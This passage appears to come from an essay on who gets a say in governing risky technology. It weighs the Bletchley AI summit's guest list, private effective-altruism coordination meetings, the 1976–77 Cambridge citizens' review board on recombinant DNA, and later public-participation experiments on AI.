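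A summit on catastrophic risk can reasonably leave out unfair lending, but that doesn't answer the complaint about who was invited. Companies came to Bletchley both as experts and as businesses with a stake in the rules. The hosts could have balanced them with more guests who had no such stake, without changing the subject. Trade unions had as much reason as anyone to care about catastrophes, since their members would be among the victims.

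The protesters' own claim to represent people also warrants some caution. The leaders of the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members, signed the protesters' letter, but few of those members can have known about it. Union leaders are at least accountable to their members, whereas most guests at a private conference have no such accountability.

Later summits were far larger, but attendance is not the same as influence, and governments still settled the declarations among themselves.

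### Meetings that publish almost nothing

Some leaders in effective altruism and AI safety also meet privately to coordinate their plans. CEA has published attendance figures for its Summit on Existential Security and anonymised survey answers from some of its other leaders' meetings, but outsiders can't follow the discussions or tell which decisions they led to.

Foundations and charities in any field normally compare plans in private, if only to avoid paying for the same work twice. The concern is that a few hundred people who control much of a small field's money and hiring can set its direction without having to defend a text, as FLI had to in 2017. They may also mislead themselves. If ten funders hear the same forecast on the same weekend and then all back the same kind of project, their agreement may be closer to one judgement than to ten independent ones. Organisers could limit this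 by asking participants for their views before and after they meet and publishing both sets of answers.

### Letting outsiders decide

Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a very different process to address recombinant DNA, the technology that the biologists had discussed at Asilomar. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard was planning a new laboratory for this research, the city council halted the work for three months and asked for a review. A protester at the hearings held a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

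Some people wanted a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this in a memorandum to the council because he thought it would create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). Instead, he appointed nine residents with no professional stake in the research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) lists clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor among the members.

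The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and the council enacted almost all of its recommendations. The board's nine residents had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. This counts against Berg's fear of public debate, but it also suggests that the rules the scientists made in private were not very different from those the public would have chosen. Like the scientists, the board considered only safety and set aside "philosophical issues" as beyond its remit.

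The process probably affected how people received the rules more than it affected their content. University scientists disliked the rules at first, and the biologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade work that NIH allowed. Companies accepted them sooner than one might expect. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it found neighbouring towns without rules less predictable, whereas an internal document said that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Another firm, the Genetics Institute, encountered 200 sceptical residents in Somerville and an organised opposition in Boston before it settled in Cambridge in 1982. That year no citizen came to the hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. Scheffler also describes how badly the city wanted jobs and tax revenue, so the review board can't fully explain this acceptance.

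Organisers have tried several kinds of public participation on AI, mostly with less power behind them:

| Process | Who took part | What it produced | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review board, 1976–77 | Nine residents | A unanimous report on recombinant DNA | The city council, by law |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Eleven members of the British public | Recommendations, after a week of events around the Bletchley summit | Nobody had to |
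| Public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot's behaviour | Anthropic, in an experimental model |
| UN call for comments, 2026 | More than 1,500 submissions | A record of what different groups wanted | Nobody had to |

Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the Bletchley letter, ran the People's Panel, which worked like a small citizens' assembly. Its eleven members heard from experts and deliberated, so their advice was better informed than answers to an opinion poll, but the panel was too small to measure public opinion.

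For the public constitution, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked people to propose principles and vote on each other's. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. Of the AI examples, this is the closest to Cambridge because someone built what the participants asked for, although Anthropic decided whether to use it.

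An open call for comments, like the one before the UN's dialogue, lets anyone raise a neglected issue. But the responses come from people and organisations with time to write them, so counting them, like counting hands at a conference, doesn't reliably measure wider opinion. On mixed panels, the public members may have little influence. NIH added a few public-interest members to its recombinant DNA committee after criticism of the 1975 meeting, but Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha question whether they had any effect on policy.

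The Cambridge board mattered because the city could ban the research and had promised to consider the board's findings. But the city's power applied only within its limits. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to a laboratory in Britain rather than wait for the city's approval. An AI company can avoid a local ban even more easily, by training a model in one place and offering it everywhere else.
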